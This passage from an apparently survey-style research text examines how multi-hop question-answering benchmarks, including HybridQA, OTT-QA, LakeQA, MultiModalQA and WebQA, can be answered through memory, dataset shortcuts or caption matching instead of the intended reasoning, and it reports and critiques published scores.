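The overall scores mostly reflect the questions about years, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions. Only 166 questions use a country, so the high scores on those questions come from a small sample. The researchers suggest that models may combine facts about countries more easily because these facts appear more often in training data.

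On a similar set of questions without these precautions against shortcuts, the models' average composability was about three times as high. The researchers also found that 85% of the questions in *Compositional Celebrities*, an older test of this ability, had a subject and an answer that appeared together in one public training collection. Models could have used that association, though this does not prove that they did.

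There is more direct evidence from OLMo 7B that a model can combine facts silently. Its developers published all of its training data in order, so the researchers could confirm that a question's subject and answer never appeared together in that data. In 12 of the 13 cases where the model successfully combined two facts, it learned the separate facts before it began to answer the full question.

Writing out the steps also helped newer models on OmanicBench's four-hop questions. A model that reasons before it answers may need little more than the individual facts to answer a two-hop question. So a correct closed-book answer can involve reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the model can connect information from sources it is given.

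### Film questions and training dates

If memory matters this much, a newer model should score higher on the same questions simply because its training data are more recent. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* with three Qwen models from Alibaba. Without search, the models answered questions about films and sports from CRAG, a test set from March 2024.

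| | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data end | June 2023 | October 2023 | Mid-2024 |
| Film questions | 24.42% | 34.27% | 43.86% |
| Sports questions | 16.17% | 23.78% | 32.71% |
| Fast-changing film facts | 5.38% | 15.58% | 22.31% |
| Fast-changing sports facts | 3.79% | 11.56% | 27.39% |

When the researchers asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune* (2021), while Qwen3 correctly answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024).

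The models differed in more than training date. They belong to three generations, and the newest, Qwen3, has 32 billion parameters instead of 72 billion. A smaller model usually stores fewer facts, so size probably worked against Qwen3. But its general ability had also improved. On LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, the rating rose from 1263 to 1347. On the usual scale, a lead of 84 points means winning about 62% of the votes, a considerable advantage. Lin and colleagues put the improvement at only 6.7%, but that percentage means little because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary.

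The dates also do not explain the first half of the rise. Accuracy on film questions rose by almost 10 percentage points from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, although their training data end only four months apart, both before March 2024. It rose by almost 10 more points with Qwen3. The dates better explain the results on fast-changing sports facts, where accuracy rose by 7.8 points from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 and by 15.8 from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. More recent data clearly helped, but the comparison does not show how much of the overall gain they caused.

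### Questions from papers newer than the models

Lin and colleagues propose a remedy, HybridRAG-Bench, which generates questions from scientific papers newer than the models' training data. The user picks a subject and a range of dates. A language model extracts facts from the papers and links them in a graph, where a path of two or more links corresponds to a multi-hop question. A language model also turns each path and the related passages into a question and answer. A final model check confirms that the evidence supports the answer and removes questions that only make sense to someone reading the paper.

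The researchers generated 2,869 questions this way, about reinforcement learning, governance and policy, and bioinformatics. Human reviewers checked 300 of them and judged that 96% were answerable and that 92% of the reference answers were correct.

The results for Qwen2.5-72B on the reinforcement-learning papers show how much the need for search depends on the type of question:

| Question type | Direct answer, no search | Step by step, no search | With text search |
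|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 21.2% | 25.2% | 53.6% |
| Multi-hop | 16.4% | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| Difficult multi-hop | 17.7% | 23.8% | 29.3% |
| Counterfactual | 68.1% | 87.0% | 48.5% |
| Open-ended | 46.0% | 50.6% | 85.1% |
| All types, including one hop with conditions | 27.1% | 35.3% | 50.4% |

Search more than doubled the model's direct-answer score on ordinary multi-hop questions. A more elaborate method, EvoReasoner, raised it to 65.9%. However, EvoReasoner uses the graph that the program built the questions from, and this may give it an advantage over systems that search only the text.

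Counterfactual questions change one detail, such as a method or a dataset, and ask how the outcome would differ. The program requests cautious reference answers, which a model can often match by general reasoning without having read the paper. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 91.9% of the counterfactual questions on the governance papers by reasoning step by step without search. These questions made up 18% of the governance set but about 42% of the model's correct answers in this condition.

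Lin and colleagues assume that models cannot answer from memory alone because the papers are newer than the models' training data. Yet without search, the seven models scored between about 20% and 44% across the three subjects. DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly better on the governance papers without search (43.6%) than with ordinary text search (41.8%). A new paper also repeats old knowledge, so its publication date does not guarantee that the answer is new, and a question about it may have an obvious answer.

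### Teaching a model new facts

In a 2026 comparison of fine-tuning and retrieval, Yang and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on recent facts. They collected Wikipedia descriptions of 2024 events in the United States and tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters and training data that ended before that year. The models chose from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

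| Model | No added knowledge | Trained on the texts | With search | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Two of the models scored barely above chance without help, as expected for events they had never read about. Training on the event texts 20 times added only 4 to 7 percentage points, while search more than doubled every model's score. Evidently, a model can't always use a fact in its training data to answer a question.

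Training on question-and-answer pairs produced the highest scores, but this does not show that the models trained this way reasoned better than the ones with search. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same pieces of text, so a model could have practised the same fact in different words. It could also have learned which kinds of options tend to be correct.

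The questions may also require less linking of facts than their label suggests. Each comes from a single piece of text about 200 tokens long, so one retrieved passage could contain all the information needed to answer it.

### Keeping memory out of the test

Using recent facts helps prevent models from already knowing the answers, but only until newer models train on later data. The film questions from March 2024 were newer than Qwen2.5's training data but older than the end of Qwen3's. HybridRAG-Bench can generate a new set of questions for each generation of models, but scores from different sets are hard to compare because one set may contain easier papers or more counterfactual questions.

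Another approach is to remove the questions that models can answer unaided. *RECON* gave 1,604 questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the documents, then dropped the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of the three answered correctly. This works with any dataset, but a question that only the strongest model can answer stays in. You et al. filtered their questions with GPT-4o-mini by default and then tested GPT-5, which may have memorized facts that the smaller model has not. The filter also has to be rerun as models learn more.

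Filtering also changes a benchmark's difficulty. According to *PAIRS*, questions that a model can answer from memory also tend to be easier when it searches, so removing them can lower the score with search even if the model was using the documents properly. A model may also guess correctly, especially on a comparison question, so a filter that relies on one attempt will remove some questions that the model did not know.

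When a benchmark uses an invented world, researchers don't have to guess what a model remembers. *SynthWorlds* (2025) uses two document collections with the same structure, one with real names and one with invented names. Without the documents, models scored about 20 on multi-hop questions in the real version and close to zero in the invented one. This difference measures the advantage of familiar facts more directly than comparing two unrelated benchmarks would.

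Search did not remove this advantage. A single search helped more in the real version than in the invented one. When models alternated between searching and reasoning, the gap shrank by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini, to roughly 15, and by 10.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, to roughly 10. Familiar names may help a model choose its next query or recognize a useful page, even when it does not remember the answer.

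The invented version also removes background knowledge that a good reader would normally use, such as which country a city is in, so a lower score can reflect unfamiliar names as well as weaker reasoning. Invented documents can still contain wording and answer-type cues that help models guess, as NeoQA's tests with missing articles showed. Later models can also train on an invented world unless its builders keep it private or generate a new one.

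Researchers can also change the model instead of the questions. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained small models on text with identifying names removed. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained this way answered 1.9% of SQuAD questions correctly without the passage, compared with 39.7% for a version trained on ordinary text. Such a model must rely on the documents it receives, but its scores do not show how much an existing model like GPT-5 relies on memory.

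## Questions that join tables and text

Most of the questions discussed so far use only text as evidence. A question that needs one fact from a table and another from a paragraph seems harder to answer with a shortcut, because a model that sees only one of them should fail. HybridQA tests this idea with Wikipedia tables and the pages linked from their cells.

### The flag-bearer table

Each crowd worker saw a table along with up to twelve opening sentences from every linked page, and wrote six questions that needed both. Chen and colleagues illustrate the task with a table of people who carried the Burmese flag at the Olympics. In simplified form, two of its rows are:

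| Games | Year | Flag bearer |
|---|---|---|
| XXXI | 2016 | Yan Naing Soe |
| XXX | 2012 | Zaw Win Thet |

The Games and the flag bearers both link to their own pages. A question might ask which event the flag bearer of the XXXI Games competed in. The intended chain runs from the table to a passage:

1. Find the row for the XXXI Games.
2. Move along the row to Yan Naing Soe.
3. Open his page, which gives the event as the men's 100 kg in judo.

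About 23% of HybridQA's questions follow this pattern. The most common pattern, at 35%, starts and ends in a passage. For example, a question might ask in which city the judoka carried the flag:

1. Find the linked page that describes a judoka, which is Yan Naing Soe's.
2. Find his name in the table and move along the row to the XXXI Games.
3. Open the page on those Games, the 2016 Summer Olympics, and read that they took place in Rio de Janeiro.

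Another 20% of the questions start in a passage and end with an answer in the table, such as a year. In 17%, the reader finds a cell by combining a condition on the table with one on a passage. Only about 4% compare several chains or look for the most extreme value among them.

### Fake hybrid questions

In a preliminary study, workers preferred to ask about the top rows of a table, so the builders highlighted regions spread evenly over each table and encouraged questions about those. Workers also liked to take answers from the first few sentences of a page. The builders used a program to locate the answers and rejected a worker's batch if all its answers came from those sentences, though a batch with one answer from further down could still pass.

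The builders had most trouble with what they call "fake" hybrid questions. One asks when the runner who carried the Burmese flag at the 2012 Olympics was born. It can be answered without checking the table for who carried the flag in 2012, because Zaw Win Thet is the only runner among the flag bearers. The word "runner" is enough to identify his page, which gives his date of birth. The word resembles an answer-type cue, but it describes the bridge entity instead of the answer.

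Five computer science graduate students looked for such questions by hand and rejected them. The builders then removed questions for which a tf-idf search could find the answer's page without the table. They also dropped questions whose answers were longer than 20 words or appeared in neither the table nor the pages. These last filters reduced about 78,000 questions to 69,611.

The tf-idf filter catches questions that share their wording with the page, but it can miss fake questions that describe the person in other words, such as "sprinter" for a page that says "runner". The graduate students had to catch those themselves.

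### One source against two

To check that the questions need both forms, the builders compared three models. The table-only model translates a question into a simple database query. The passage-only model picks five linked pages by word matching and reads them with BERT. The combined model, HYBRIDER, uses the table and the pages. The results are exact-match scores on the test questions:

| Model | All questions | Answer in the table | Answer in a passage |
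|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 8.3% | 14.2% | 2.6% |
| Passages only | 19.1% | 8.9% | 25.5% |
| Both | 43.8% | 56.2% | 37.5% |

Crowd workers scored 88.2% on a sample of 500 questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap between the models is strong evidence of the need to combine tables and text.

The breakdown by answer location weakens this conclusion. About three quarters of the gap between the passage-only and combined models comes from questions whose answer is in the table. The passage-only model can answer those only if the same words also appear in a passage, so it would do badly even on questions that need only the table. When the answer is in a passage, the passage-only model scores about two thirds as high as the combined model.

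Low scores can also reflect weak models. The passage-only model could read only 512 tokens at a time, and the table-only model could write only simple queries, so better single-source models might have scored higher on the same questions.

A question that needs both the table and the text may still not need every intended step. For the question about the judoka's city, a system could use the table only to learn which linked pages describe Olympic Games, then guess among their host cities without ever identifying the judoka. Removing the whole table or all the passages cannot detect this, because the system uses both. To test a particular step, researchers would have to remove only the page or row that step uses, as Trivedi and colleagues did with paragraphs.

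HYBRIDER's own errors show where its difficulties lay. It first links the question to cells, then ranks them, moves to another cell in the row if necessary, and finally reads the answer. Multiplying the success rates of these four steps gives roughly its overall accuracy:

$$0.874 \times 0.879 \times 0.892 \times 0.619 \approx 0.42$$

The first three steps, which connect the sources, succeeded together about 69% of the time. The last step, reading the answer from the chosen cell or its linked passage, succeeded only 62% of the time. Much of the possible improvement was therefore in ordinary reading.

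### Choosing one cell

Later systems confirmed this. *ReasonBERT* (Deng, Su and colleagues, 2021) merged the ranking and moving steps into one. Its system picks a cell, then reads the table's header, the cell's row and the passage that the cell links to. With existing language models, it picked the right cell 73.3% of the time and scored 63.3 F1 on the test questions. Further training on linked sentences and tables from Wikipedia raised these figures to 76.1% and 65.3.

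*S3HQA* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses whole rows instead. The system passes on one row and its linked passages for bridge questions, and several rows for comparisons and counting.

| System | Right cell or row chosen first | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYBRIDER | 68.5% | 43.8% | 50.6 |
| Deng and colleagues, existing models | 73.3% | 56.1% | 63.3 |
| Deng and colleagues, with extra training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 65.3 |
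| Lei and colleagues | 88.0% (row) | 67.9% | 75.5 |

The second system was only 5 points better than the first at choosing the right cell, but 12 points better on exact match. Most of the exact-match gain probably came from better reading rather than better linking.

Choosing one cell can take more than one step. For each candidate cell, the selector used by Deng and colleagues receives the whole row and, if the question matched a linked passage, a sentence from that passage. It can therefore combine the fact that a cell links to a judoka with a year in the same row. This links sources only in a limited way, because the hyperlink already connects the person to the passage and the row connects the person to the year. In about 96% of the questions, the intended chain stays within one row after it finds its starting point. The tables average 15.7 rows, so much of the task is choosing one row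 out of about sixteen.

The training labels add some uncertainty because HybridQA does not record where each answer comes from, so programs look for places where the answer's text appears. Lei and colleagues give the example of a question about the year an athlete from Walnut competed at the Rome Olympics. The answer, 1960, is in the passage about Chuan-Kwang Yang, but "1960" also appears in two table rows about other athletes. A program that matches text will label those rows as evidence too.

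Lei and colleagues reduced the problem by first training a model on questions whose answer appears only once, then using it to judge the possible answer locations for the remaining questions. Without this step, one version of their system chose the right row 84.1% of the time instead of 87.3%.

They also gave their selected evidence to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had no training on HybridQA. Its exact-match score on the development questions was 33.1% when it answered directly and 60.3% when it was given two examples and reasoned step by step. Part of the rise may come from learning the expected answer format, since its direct answers already reached 50.5 F1.

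### Training on one source at a time

Another way to test whether a benchmark requires linking is to train a model without examples of it. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Multi-hop Question Answering by Question Generation*, trained HYBRIDER on questions written by a program. Some questions used only a table or only a passage, and others joined the two.

To join a table and a passage, the program finds an entity that appears in both. For example, if both mention the cyclist Kirsten Wild, it turns the passage into a question about her date of birth, then replaces her name with a description from the table, "the Dutch athlete who won bronze at Apeldoorn in 2011". The results table gives F1 scores on HybridQA's human-written development questions.

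| Training questions | Answer in the table | Answer in a passage | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 14.9 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Table only | 23.3 | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| Both kinds, not joined | 19.2 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| Table to passage | 15.2 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| Passage to table | 47.9 | 1.9 | 19.8 |
| Both joined kinds | 37.1 | 23.4 | 28.2 |

Removing the least natural questions raised the last total to 30.5. The same model scored 50.0 when it trained on HybridQA's own questions.

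The results partly reflect where the answers were in each model's training questions. The model trained only on passage-to-table questions almost never found an answer in a passage. But this does not explain the difference between the second and fifth rows, because both sets of training questions have their answers in tables. The joined questions still raised the score on such answers from 23.3 to 47.9. They also resemble HybridQA's questions in style, which may account for some of the gain.

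A model trained only on SQuAD's single-paragraph questions scored 62.8 F1 on HotpotQA, about three quarters of the 82.8 it reached with HotpotQA's own training data. But on HybridQA, the best single-source training reached only a quarter of the score achieved with HybridQA's own training data. Pan and colleagues suggest that word-matching shortcuts in HotpotQA may explain the difference.

The comparison is inexact because people wrote SQuAD's questions, while a program wrote the single-source questions for HybridQA. HYBRIDER also has a separate component for moving between cells, which single-source questions cannot train properly. Still, the comparison is better evidence than the original baselines that some ability to connect a table with a passage improves scores on HybridQA.

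### When the system has to find the table

HybridQA gives a system the right table and its links. In *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2020) turned it into an open test called OTT-QA, in which the system must search more than 400,000 tables and five million passages. Workers first had to rewrite the questions, because a phrase like "the players" is clear next to a table of Dutch players but not to a reader who still has to find that table. The researchers also added 2,200 questions about new tables and removed the hyperlinks from the test tables, since most tables outside Wikipedia have none.

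One question is how many points per game LeBron James scored in the NBA season that COVID-19 interrupted. The answer, 25.3, is in a table of career statistics, but the table does not mention COVID-19. A system is meant to learn from a passage that this was the 2019–20 season, and then look up that season's row.

The builders made this easier by joining tables to passages before any search takes place:

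1. A program cuts each table into rows and adds the table's title and headings to each row.
2. A language model predicts the titles of the pages that the cells refer to. In a football table, for instance, "Penn State" means the team and not the university.
3. A word-matching search finds those pages.
4. The program stores the row and the pages together as one block.

The block for LeBron James's 2019–20 season now contains his name, his points and the text about COVID-19, so a single search with the words of the question can find it. The system no longer has to find the season first and then search again with it, because the program connected the row to the season's page before it received the question.

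Joining improved the search considerably. Chen and colleagues measured how often the block with the answer was within the first 4,096 tokens of results. With word matching, this rose from 35.8% to 48.1%. With vectors, it rose from 27.2% to 52.4%. The effect on test answers also depended on whether the model read the results separately or together:

| Search and reading | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Tables only, read together | 4.4% |
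| Passages only, read together | 8.8% |
| Repeated search, read separately | 9.6% |
| Joined blocks, read separately | 13.4% |
| Repeated search, read together | 16.9% |
| Joined blocks, read together | 27.2% |
| Joined blocks with Wikipedia's real links, read together | 35.0% |
| Right table and links supplied, no search | 43.0% |

Joined blocks raised the score by 4 points when the model read the results separately and by 10 when it read them together. The researchers suggest that joined blocks are more likely to contain related evidence, which a model can use to compare candidates. Replacing the predicted links with Wikipedia's own links added another 8 points, so a good part of the score depends on the program that joins the sources rather than the model that answers.

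The paper's best system failed to find the right block for 49% of the questions analyzed. For another 23%, it found the block but chose the wrong text. The remaining 28% matches its score on the development set.

The single-source scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the questions need both tables and text. The builders examined 100 questions by hand and found that 9% could be answered from one passage and 18% from two, because Wikipedia repeats many facts in tables and text. The passage-only system scored just 8.8%, so it evidently missed many questions that text alone could have answered. Its low score is therefore poor evidence of how many questions need a table.

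Later systems kept the joined blocks. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2022) used them in *Reasoning over Hybrid Chain for Table-and-Text Open Domain QA* and scored 32.5% on the test. Their first search result came from the right table 49.0% of the time, but it both came from the right table and contained the answer only 16.3% of the time. Papers that report only how often a search finds the right table therefore make the search look better than it is.

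They also had the system pick a chain of cells and sentences before answering, which raised its development score from 29.4% to 33.2%. OTT-QA has no recorded chains, so a program made the training examples by finding the shortest paths from the question to the answer and choosing the one with the most similar wording. If a question has a shortcut, the program is likely to choose it, and the system then learns it as the correct chain.

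In an example from *Denoising Table-Text Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), two joined blocks contain the answer "Sydney", but only one meets the question's conditions. A retriever trained on every block that contains the answer will learn from the wrong one too. Each block also holds only one table row, so it can't show how that row ranks against the others.

### LakeQA

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LAKEQA* that the older benchmarks require too few steps. By their count, a question needs an average of 1.76 documents in HybridQA and 1.77 in OTT-QA. Since every question needs at least one document, at least 24% of the HybridQA questions they counted need only one. The true share may be higher, because their counts can overstate how many documents a question needs. They put HotpotQA at exactly 2.00, although many of its questions can be solved with one paragraph.

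The LakeQA benchmark combines Wikipedia with Data.gov, the US government's collection of public data. It contains about 40 million files, including tables with millions of rows. Its 1,007 questions require an average of about two Wikipedia documents and eleven government ones each.

Annotators built each question as a chain of sub-questions. They turned a fact from one document into a sub-question, then looked for another document that could supply a sub-question depending on that answer. One chain requires finding the neighbourhoods around Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, then their elementary schools, then the schools with small classes, and finally the one of these that reported the fewest violent incidents. The annotators rewrote each chain as a single question, leaving out terms that would reveal a file's name. At least four people reviewed each question.

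The guidelines warn against conditions that let a solver skip a step. One example is a question about the first lady who is African American and married to the president born in Hawaii. The first condition is enough to identify her, so a solver doesn't need to work out who the president is.

A worked example in *LAKEQA* has a similar weakness. The answer is the number of students in the school district of a city in eastern Washington. The intended solution uses four years of school test results, county borders and census figures to find the county. But the question also includes the fact that the city hosts the land-grant university. A model that can identify this from memory as Washington State University, in Pullman, can skip those steps and look up the Pullman school district's enrolment.

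The models could search for documents by name or keyword, open files and run code. The table shows how many questions they answered exactly, and how much of the gold evidence they found by searching and then opened.

| Model | Exact match | Gold documents returned | Gold documents opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.9% | 42.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.4% | 38.9% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.0% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
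| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.4% | 26.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.2% | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.2% |

On a subset of 135 questions, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% and Sonnet scored 33.3%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not measure what current models can do.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding documents, not reasoning over them. Accuracy also fell as questions required more documents. But DeepSeek-R1 answered 16% of the questions correctly after opening almost none of the gold evidence, and did better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which opened far more of it. Most of DeepSeek-R1's correct answers must have come from elsewhere, such as memory, guessing or other files with the same facts.

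The failures on the smaller subset also differ by model. GPT-5-mini's searches returned none of the required datasets for 112 of the 135 questions. GPT-5.2 most often failed by not opening a required file that its search had returned (56 cases). Sonnet most often failed by giving a wrong answer after it had examined at least one required file (49 cases). Sonnet may have lacked other necessary files in some of those cases, but finding a relevant document was often not enough even for this model, the strongest of the three.

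## Questions that add images

Pictures record details that text often leaves out, such as what a statue is holding or who appears on a film poster. MultiModalQA combines such details with facts from Wikipedia's tables and paragraphs. One of its questions is about the films of the actor Ben Piazza. It asks which came earlier, the one that starred Sylvester Stallone's son or the one with half of a lady's face on its poster. The intended solution uses all three kinds of source:

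1. Learn from a paragraph about Sage Stallone that he was in *Rocky V*.
2. Look through the posters for half of a lady's face, which is on the one for *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon*.
3. Find both films in the table of Piazza's roles and compare their years, 1990 and 1970.

### Building MultiModalQA

Talmor and colleagues started from a January 2020 copy of Wikipedia and kept about 700,000 tables that had 10 to 25 rows and at least three associated images. They built a set of images and paragraphs around each table.

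They gathered questions about each kind of source separately. A program wrote the table questions from column headings and cell values. Crowd workers wrote the image questions, some about a single picture and others about a whole column of pictures, such as which of several statues include a horse. The text questions came from existing datasets. A program then joined questions using three operations:

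- *Compose* replaces a name in one question with a second question that has this name as its answer. "Where was Barack Obama born?" and "Who was the 44th president of the USA?" become "Where was the 44th president of the USA born?"
- *Intersect* asks for whatever satisfies two questions at once.
- *Compare* asks which of two entities has, for example, the earlier date in the table.

There are 16 templates, four for unjoined questions and twelve for combinations. Crowd workers rephrased the program's clumsy wording. They earned a bonus for changing it substantially, and another if a baseline model answered their first version correctly but got a revised one wrong.

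Of the 29,918 questions in MultiModalQA, 35.7% are cross-source, meaning they combine more than one kind of source. The share is 40.1% in the development and test sets, so an overall score depends more on questions about a single kind of source.

### Borrowed text questions

Of the 12,623 text questions the researchers collected, 4,733 come from HotpotQA. Another 6,644 are Google queries from Natural Questions, most of which a single paragraph can answer, and 1,246 are yes/no questions from BoolQ.

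The HotpotQA questions in MultiModalQA may still have some of their shortcuts. MultiModalQA uses its own distractors, so HotpotQA's weak ones do not carry over, but some HotpotQA questions need only one step whatever the distractors are.

Joining such a question to an image could create a new shortcut. If the program replaced "Kaiser Ventures" with a description of the company's logo in the question about its founder, the phrase "father of modern American shipbuilding" would still identify him. A system could then answer without using the image. It is unclear how often this happens in the dataset.

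MultiModalQA's single-source questions can also require two steps. A question borrowed from HotpotQA that requires two paragraphs counts as single-source, because both paragraphs are text.

### One source or two steps

Talmor and colleagues compared four systems with people. One system was given only the question, and another only the sources. A third predicted which kind of source would contain the answer and used only that one. The fourth, a two-step model, answered the first part of the question from one source and then passed that answer to a second step. Nine people answered a sample of 145 questions. The table gives F1 scores.

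| System | Single-source questions | Cross-source questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.0 | 19.5 |
| Sources only | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| One kind of source | 57.1 | 38.2 |
| Two steps | 58.8 | 51.7 |
| People | 92.5 | 90.1 |

The researchers suspect that the question-only system gained from guessing on comparison questions, which usually name one of the two possible answers.

The second step helped mainly on the cross-source questions, as it should. Even on those, the system with one kind of source scored almost three quarters as high as the two-step model. It may have guessed from the expected type of answer, or the questions may have contained enough clues to be answered without the other source.

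The researchers also checked how the two-step model's final answers depended on its first step. The model scored 63.9 F1 when its first answer was right and 37.4 when that answer was wrong. They conclude that the model relies on the first answer and is "effectively performing multi-hop reasoning".

However, 37.4 is a high score for questions on which the first step has failed. If these figures cover the same questions as the overall score of 51.7, the first step was right about 54% of the time:

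$$0.54 \times 63.9 + 0.46 \times 37.4 \approx 51.7$$

About a third of the model's score then came from questions on which it got the first step wrong. This is possible because the second step receives the full question again, along with the first answer. If the rest of the question is enough to find the final answer, a wrong first answer may not affect the result.

The scores for each operation show where this is most likely:

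| Operation | F1 on the first step | F1 on the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compose | 62.3 | 50.8 |
| Compare | 55.7 | 61.1 |
| Intersect | 33.5 | 55.1 |

In a strict chain, errors in the first step should carry over to the final answer, as they seem to with Compose. With the other two operations, the model did better on the final answer than on the first step. Lucky guesses can explain this for comparisons. For Intersect questions, the first answer is often a list, and a list with some wrong entries can still contain the right one, so some of the 37.4 may come from first steps that were only partly wrong.

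The gap between 63.9 and 37.4 could also exaggerate the model's reliance on its first step, because questions with an easy first step may be easier overall. A fairer test would give the model each question twice, once with the right answer to the first step and once with a wrong one.

### Names, templates and distractors

MultiModalQA's image model receives the name of the pictured entity along with each image. One question asks what role Kym Karath played in the TV show whose poster features a dog. The two-step model correctly chose *Lassie* and then found the role, Kathy Vaughn. But a model that has learned that Lassie is a dog can choose the show by its name, without using the poster.

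The name is a shortcut only when it reveals what the picture shows. In other questions, it is a legitimate way to find the picture. For example, a model that has worked out which film a question is about needs the film's name to find the right poster, but it still has to look at the poster to count the people on it.

The templates provide another cue. A program that read only the question identified which of the 16 templates it came from 91.5% of the time. The template specifies which sources to use and in what order, so a system hardly has to plan. Talmor and colleagues take this accuracy as a sign that the real difficulty lies in reasoning over the sources, but Chang, Cao and colleagues (2021) argue in *WebQA* that once a system has recognised the template, it only has to fill in the blanks. Still, the two-step model used these predictions and scored only 51.7, so filling in the blanks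 was not easy in 2021.

For questions about a single image, a program randomly picked up to 15 other images from the same table as distractors. These often show the same kind of thing, such as other film posters, so they are better distractors than unrelated pictures, but nobody chose them to be easily confused with the right image. For example, one question asks what weapon a statue in Nottingham is holding. If no other statue in the table holds a weapon, a model can find the right image by the weapon alone, without using the location.

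The text distractors resemble the question in meaning, but none contains the exact answer, so that no distractor accidentally answers the question. As a result, a name that appears in many of the paragraphs is probably wrong, and a trained model could learn this pattern.

Talmor and colleagues checked 50 of the joined questions by hand, using Min and colleagues' categories. They judged that 92% required several steps, 6% had weak distractors and 2% had redundant evidence. For example, a question about "which Donald Trump TV show" has some further property contains redundant evidence, because only one show stars him.

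This is much better than the 27% that Min and colleagues found for HotpotQA's bridge questions. But the sample is small, and the builders were checking their own dataset. HotpotQA's builders had also found few one-step questions in theirs. In addition, a third of the two-step model's score seems to come from questions where its first step was wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the 92%, unless many of those answers were guesses or had partly correct first steps.

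### Looking or guessing in WebQA

Chang and colleagues had people write the questions instead of using templates. Each worker saw six related images from Wikimedia Commons, the collection of media files used by Wikipedia, with a description of each. The worker wrote three questions, each using one or two of the images. Workers could use the descriptions to confirm names and places, but the answer had to come from the picture itself. One worker asked which of two festivals, one in Austria and one in Japan, has a castle visible in the background.

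WebQA has about 25,000 image questions and 24,000 text questions. Only 44% of the image questions require two or more images, and none requires both an image and a separate paragraph. WebQA still counts every image question as multi-source, because a system has to connect each image with its description.

They tried to make guessing harder in the test set. For questions about colours, shapes and numbers, they made sure the most common answer in training was not also the most common in the test. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, they trained models on ten random splits of the data and moved the questions that the models kept getting wrong into the test set.

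They then tested two systems with and without the gold evidence. One was VLP, a model for images and text that they trained on WebQA. The other used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The table gives accuracy, with the image categories combined into an average weighted by number of questions.

| System | Image questions, no sources | Image questions, gold evidence | Text questions, no sources | Text questions, gold evidence |
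|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP | 27.0% | 28.6% | 18.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-3 | 44.1% | 46.0% | 42.8% | 74.8% |

The gold evidence helped greatly with text questions but hardly at all with image questions. One wrong answer suggests that the models may have guessed what was most common instead of using the image. When asked what a sculpted bust in a Prague library is wearing on its head, a model answered "a helmet", which is far more common headwear than the wreath of flowers the bust wears.

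The results do not mean that the questions can be answered equally well without the pictures. People scored between 88% and 100% on the different kinds of image question. GPT-3 received no pictures, only their descriptions, a computer-written caption and a list of detected objects. If these left out the flowers, it had no way to find the answer.

The careful selection of test questions also pushed some scores below chance. VLP scored about 17% on yes/no questions, where a coin flip would score 50%. A low score on such a test is a poor guide to how well guessing would work on ordinary questions.

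### Finding an image by its caption

In the open setting, a system has to find the right picture before answering. One WebQA question asks what water-related object sits in front of the Torre del Reloj. The tower's name is probably in the picture's description, so a search can find the picture by matching text.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Vision-Language Dense Retrieval*, measured how much such searches depend on descriptions, which they call captions. Their search model adds the picture's vector to the caption's and compares the sum with the question's vector. To score the search, they took the rank *r* of the first relevant result for each of *n* questions and computed

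$$\text{MRR@10} = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

A question scores zero if none of the first ten results is relevant. A search that always ranks the right image first scores 100, and one that always ranks it second scores 50.

*MARVEL* (2023) repeats the experiment with a stronger model. *MARVEL* (2023) also tests a search on general web images, with similar results. These are the scores for finding WebQA's images:

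| Search model | Picture and caption | Caption only | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL, in Liu and colleagues | 48.7 | 51.6 | 3.7 |
| CLIP, in Liu and colleagues | 60.0 | 58.2 | 17.7 |
| MARVEL | 66.1 | 64.3 | 3.9 |

Searching with captions alone worked almost as well as searching with captions and pictures together, and for VinVL it worked better. With pictures alone, all three searches mostly failed. A good search score on WebQA is therefore mainly evidence of text matching.

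A caption that names the Torre del Reloj leads a system to the picture but doesn't give the answer, because the system still has to look at the picture to see what stands in front of the tower. The caption already links the picture to a name, much as a program in OTT-QA joins table rows to pages in advance.

Captions help less when they add no information to the image. In *mRAG* (2025), the query is an image, and adding a computer-written caption raised the share of gold evidence ranked first by only about 1%. Such a caption describes what is visible, while a human description often includes a name that can't be determined from the image.

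Search programs also struggled to choose between images and text. Chang and colleagues found that CLIP ranked every text passage above every image, so they told it which kind of source to search. This help may not have made the task much easier, because the kind of source is another part of the task that can be predicted from the question's wording, and a simple classifier did so almost perfectly.

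### Pictures in place of names

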